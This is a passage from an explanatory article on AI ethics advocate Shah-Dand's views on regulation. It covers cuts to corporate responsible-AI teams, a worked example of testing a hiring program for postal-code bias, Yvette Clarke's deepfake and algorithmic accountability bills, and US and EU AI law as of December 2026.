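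Before any of these cuts, Shah-Dand's firm, Lighthouse3, had published a post recommending a "Center of Excellence for Ethical AI". The firm argued that global companies needed a central group to coordinate ethics work across their divisions. Twitch, by making everyone responsible for bias, seems to have spread the work across the company without a central group to coordinate it. Microsoft is harder to judge because it still had a central Office of Responsible AI.

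The number of people matters less than whether any of them can delay a launch, which is how Biddle and colleagues propose testing whether an ethics office is symbolic. A specialist in a product group usually has a manager who wants the product finished, and will find it awkward to object unless someone outside the group can back the objection. Microsoft probably kept more oversight than the closure of one team implied, but it is impossible to tell from a headcount whether it kept as much as before.

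### What happened next

Meta kept reorganising. In November 2023 it split up a separate responsible-AI team and moved most of its members into the group building generative AI. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. Correct sorting would give reviewers more time for difficult cases, but it depends partly on product teams' answers, which will leave out any dangers the teams haven't noticed.

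OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, closed its mission alignment team in February 2026 and reassigned its members. The team had explained the company's mission to employees and the public. It was not a responsible-AI team like the one Microsoft had cut, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI checks its products.

In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It had made the promise in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, according to Fortune (2025). In 2024, Google fired dozens of employees who protested against an Israeli military contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to the staff that "this is a business."

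## What rules does she want for AI companies?

Google could drop its promise about weapons because no law had required it to make one. Shah-Dand mainly wants AI companies and their customers to obey the rules that already apply to everyone else. In the Schneider Electric podcast, she complained that hype leads people to treat AI as something magical, "so different rules apply to it". She thinks a company should start with what the law requires, including rules on civil rights and data privacy that are older than ChatGPT, and work out how it applies to the technology.

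Her main example is a car without seat belts, which she thinks nobody would buy. But drivers bought such cars for decades, and US federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. The comparison therefore makes a stronger case for binding regulation than the one she drew from it, about what a sensible customer would accept.

The seat belt comparison fits hiring programs less well, because a seat belt protects the people in the car and job applicants are more like pedestrians. Brakes would be a closer comparison, since they also protect people outside the car.

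Calling AI a product like any other also doesn't settle which rules should apply, because the law treats products differently. A carpenter can sell a chair without permission, but a drug company must run trials first. A speaker in the podcast *How is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) shaping our human experience?* also compared AI rules to seat belts, but added that the rules should vary with the use, as speed limits vary from place to place. Shah-Dand doesn't say whether a hiring program should have to go through trials before it is sold, as a drug does.

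Part of her claim is now law in the European Union. According to InfoQ (2026), Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher in WAIE's hall of fame, explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts digital products as products, so many ordinary product rules now cover AI too. Bryson concludes that a company should not deliver a system if it can't tell whether the system's outputs are acceptable.

Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, takes a similar view of the United States. In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI as unregulated* (2025), she predicts many court cases about how the law applies to AI. Women in AI Ethics, however, says its library classes covered the "basics of AI regulation (or lack thereof)". Both descriptions are fair, because discrimination law covers an unfair hiring decision whether a manager or a program made it, but few US laws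 require a company to test the program beforehand.

### What should a company check before it buys a hiring program?

A company might rank applicants for warehouse jobs with a program that a vendor built from records of past employees. If the program gives lower scores to people from postal codes where employees tended to leave early, it may reject good applicants from one group without recording anyone's race, because people of different races and incomes often live in different areas.

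This is the postal-code problem from Shah-Dand's training sessions. She wants all the relevant departments involved from the start, but she doesn't say who should do what. One reasonable division would begin before the company signs a contract. Its lawyers would work out which discrimination laws apply and insist on the right to test the program. Privacy and compliance staff would find out which applicant details the program uses, where the vendor got its records and whether the people in them had consented. Recruiters would decide which details matter to the job. An address might seem relevant if the shift starts at five in the morning, but the company could ask applicants whether they can get there on time.

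The next step would be a trial on old applications, before the program affects anyone. Personnel analysts could submit 200 applications twice, changing only the postal code. If the scores change, the program is using the postal code. Deleting it might not solve the problem, because a school's name can also indicate where an applicant lives. The analysts should therefore compare results as well. If the program recommends 40 of 100 applicants from one side of town and only 20 of 100 equally qualified applicants from the other, the lawyers need to know before the launch.

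Recruiters should also check that the program measures something useful. Washingtonian (2026) reported that testers completed an automated video interview entirely in a foreign language and still received a high score.

Shah-Dand recommends that companies keep measuring a system's performance after they adopt it, so the analysts should repeat their tests when the vendor updates the program. They should also keep the results. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim in California, as are the quality and date of the tests and the company's response to them. If an employer found the gap between the two sides of town and launched anyway, its test results would be strong evidence against it.

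This approach leaves most of the checking to the buyer. A large company with lawyers and analysts can manage it, but a restaurant owner who rents the same program for a few dollars a month probably can't. Neither is likely to consult the applicants whom the program may penalize for their postal code. That is a good reason to put some of the duty on the vendor, which can test the program once for all its customers.

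### The event with Yvette Clarke

Shah-Dand came closest to endorsing a new law in March 2024, when she invited Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress, to the Brooklyn Public Library. The announcement, published in Brooklyn Paper as *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and other AI-Generated Threats to Women and Democracy* (2024), advertised a conversation about image abuse, AI literacy and Clarke's "latest bill", which concerned watermarks on AI-generated images and recourse for victims. It cited a 2019 report that non-consensual pornography made up 96% of all deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people).

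The conversation never took place because protesters interrupted the event on 26 March. Shah-Dand described what happened in *Fighting for OUR right to be heard* (2024), a Women in AI Ethics post that she signed. She thanked Clarke for staying to listen to the protesters and objected to a man who, she wrote, claimed to represent oppressed women while shouting down the women of colour in the audience.

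In the same post, she wrote that she had invited Clarke to discuss "the need for urgent legislative action" on AI-generated harms to women and democracy. This is her clearest statement in favour of new laws. She did not name a specific bill, and said that WAIE was not "a political lobby group".

The announcement didn't name the bill either, but its description fits one that Clarke had introduced six months earlier. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023), anyone who made a deepfake to put online would have had to label it. A video with sound would have needed a spoken warning, a written warning on screen throughout, a link or icon, and built-in technology identifying it as fake. The bill exempted parody that no reasonable person would mistake for the real thing.

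Someone who knowingly left the label off a sexual deepfake to humiliate the person in it could have gone to prison for up to five years. Any unlabelled deepfake could have brought a civil penalty of up to $150,000, and the person it depicted could have sued. Companies selling deepfake tools would have had to make sure the tools could add the labels, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have enforced this. According to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2023), social media platforms would also have had to detect deepfakes.

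The bill was an example of binding regulation, but it let victims sue only over a missing or altered label. A woman shown in a clearly labelled pornographic fake would have had no claim under it, though other laws might have helped her.

The bill never became law. LegiScan's *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023) shows it still in a House subcommittee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Clarke does not seem to have reintroduced it.

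Congress has since dealt with image abuse more directly through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. According to AI Law Wiki, platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images when people report them. The Justice Department enforces the criminal law and the FTC enforces the platforms' duties.

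In 2026 the Senate passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which would let victims sue. But Aikey (2026), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, expects them to have difficulty using it. In August 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still the only enacted law among the selected bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Another of Clarke's bills would do more for the warehouse applicant, though it wasn't on the event's announced agenda. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 would make large companies assess the automated systems they use or sell for important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and credit. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* (2026), companies with more than $50 million in revenue would have to test these systems before and after launch and file public reports with the FTC. The Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke says a 2023 version would also have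 given the FTC 75 more staff.

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the House bill was still in committee at the end of August 2026. Six organisations had endorsed the bill when the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) announced it, and WAIE was not among them.

### How specific is Shah-Dand?

Her proposals are vague compared with these bills. She meant her podcast questions about training material for customers to ask, though a legislature could turn them into disclosure requirements. She named no regulator or penalty. She also did not say whether the vendor or the employer should pay when a hiring program discriminates, whether anyone should inspect such programs before they are sold, or whether the law should ban any uses of AI.

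Clarke's deepfake bill answered most of these questions for one kind of harm, but inviting Clarke to discuss it doesn't mean Shah-Dand endorsed every clause. In a 2021 newsletter, Shah-Dand's firm suggested reining in big tech, which was even vaguer. In a 2025 interview, One Giant Leap's *AI Ethics*, she talked about "AI guardrails", but she meant safeguards that legal, personnel, risk and compliance staff could help build. She seems to have made no public statement about a particular law in 2025 or 2026.

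Nearly everyone, including the companies Shah-Dand criticises, can agree that AI should obey the law. They disagree about who must test a product, who may see the results and what happens if it fails. As an adviser, she has no obligation to draft legislation, but it is hard to know what she thinks on these points.

### Would voluntary rules work faster?

A legislature may take years to change the law, and in the meantime companies write their own rules, which they can change in an afternoon. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute points out in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that lawmaking is slow partly for a good reason, since lawmakers have to hear many points of view and answer to voters.

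This speed has some value. After *Gender Shades*, three companies released better programs within seven months. Clarke's bill on automated decisions, first introduced in 2019, was still in committee seven years later. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, has supported the bill since it was first introduced. In July 2023, the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke welcomed voluntary commitments by seven AI companies as "a strong first step". But in The Record's *Rep. Yvette Clarke on AI-fueled disinformation*, published shortly before the 2024 election, she blamed inaction by both platforms and lawmakers for making the problem worse.

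Companies can also drop voluntary rules as quickly as they adopt them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI* recommends laws that make companies look for risks and reduce them at every stage. Lawmakers wouldn't have to predict every new product, because they would set this duty once and leave each company to work out how to test its own products.

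Shah-Dand's reliance on existing law is another answer, because discrimination in hiring is already illegal and Congress doesn't have to act first. But a court can usually help an applicant only after a program has done the harm, and only if the applicant finds out about it.

### Are audits and disclosure enough?

Legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues make the opposite criticism in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025). They argue that transparency, bias reduction, ethics codes and individual control over data are useful but can't bring AI under the rule of law by themselves. They also consider audits and certifications half measures without enforceable limits. They want lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies, regulate product design, ban the most dangerous systems and let people sue.

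Their argument exposes a gap in Shah-Dand's position. Suppose the analysts remove all bias from the hiring program, so that it treats both sides of town equally. If it works by searching applicants' faces for signs of enthusiasm, it may still be something employers shouldn't be free to use. Shah-Dand's consultants ask whether a product works for the client, while Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to consider whether some products should exist. Clarke's labelling rule has a similar weakness, since a humiliating video labelled as fake stays online.

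Shah-Dand would probably accept much of this. Hartzog and colleagues dismiss ethics boards that can't change a company's products as "guardrail theater", and she makes a similar complaint about companies that make up their own rules.

But their remedies have problems too. A duty of loyalty makes sense between a chatbot company and its users. A company that sells hiring software to employers, though, can hardly be loyal both to an employer and to everyone that employer rejects. For hiring, clear design rules and a right to sue look more promising.

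Tougher laws also need enough votes to pass. About 9% of the state AI bills tracked in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) passed, and most of those concerned governments' own use of AI or state investment. Lawmakers were moving away from broad laws, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024, towards narrower disclosure rules. Many legislatures may pass only half measures for now. Even so, an audit that the law requires would protect the warehouse applicant better than one the employer can skip.

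### The law in December 2026

The FTC is now doing something close to what Shah-Dand recommends. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". It didn't need a new AI law to issue the subpoenas. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't show that either company broke the law.

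Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2026, Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" described three major proposals, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The three proposals probably wouldn't cover an ordinary program for sorting job applications.

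None of these proposals would override stronger state laws, but the White House has been trying to weaken some of those laws. Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap Shah Quoted in Trump Calls for Federal Policy Framework Preempting State AI Laws* describes an executive order requiring the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Other proposals to override state AI laws often make an exception for "generally applicable" laws, the kind Shah-Dand relies on. But experts agree on very little about what that phrase means, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. An ordinary ban on hiring discrimination would presumably survive, but California's rules on testing hiring software might not.

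The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which came into effect in August 2024, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2025). Its duties start in stages. InfoQ reports that Bryson calls it the most boring of the EU's four main digital laws. She says it requires a company building a system that could alter people's lives to work competently and be able to prove that it followed good practice. Shah-Dand asks much the same of her clients, but they don't have to follow her advice.
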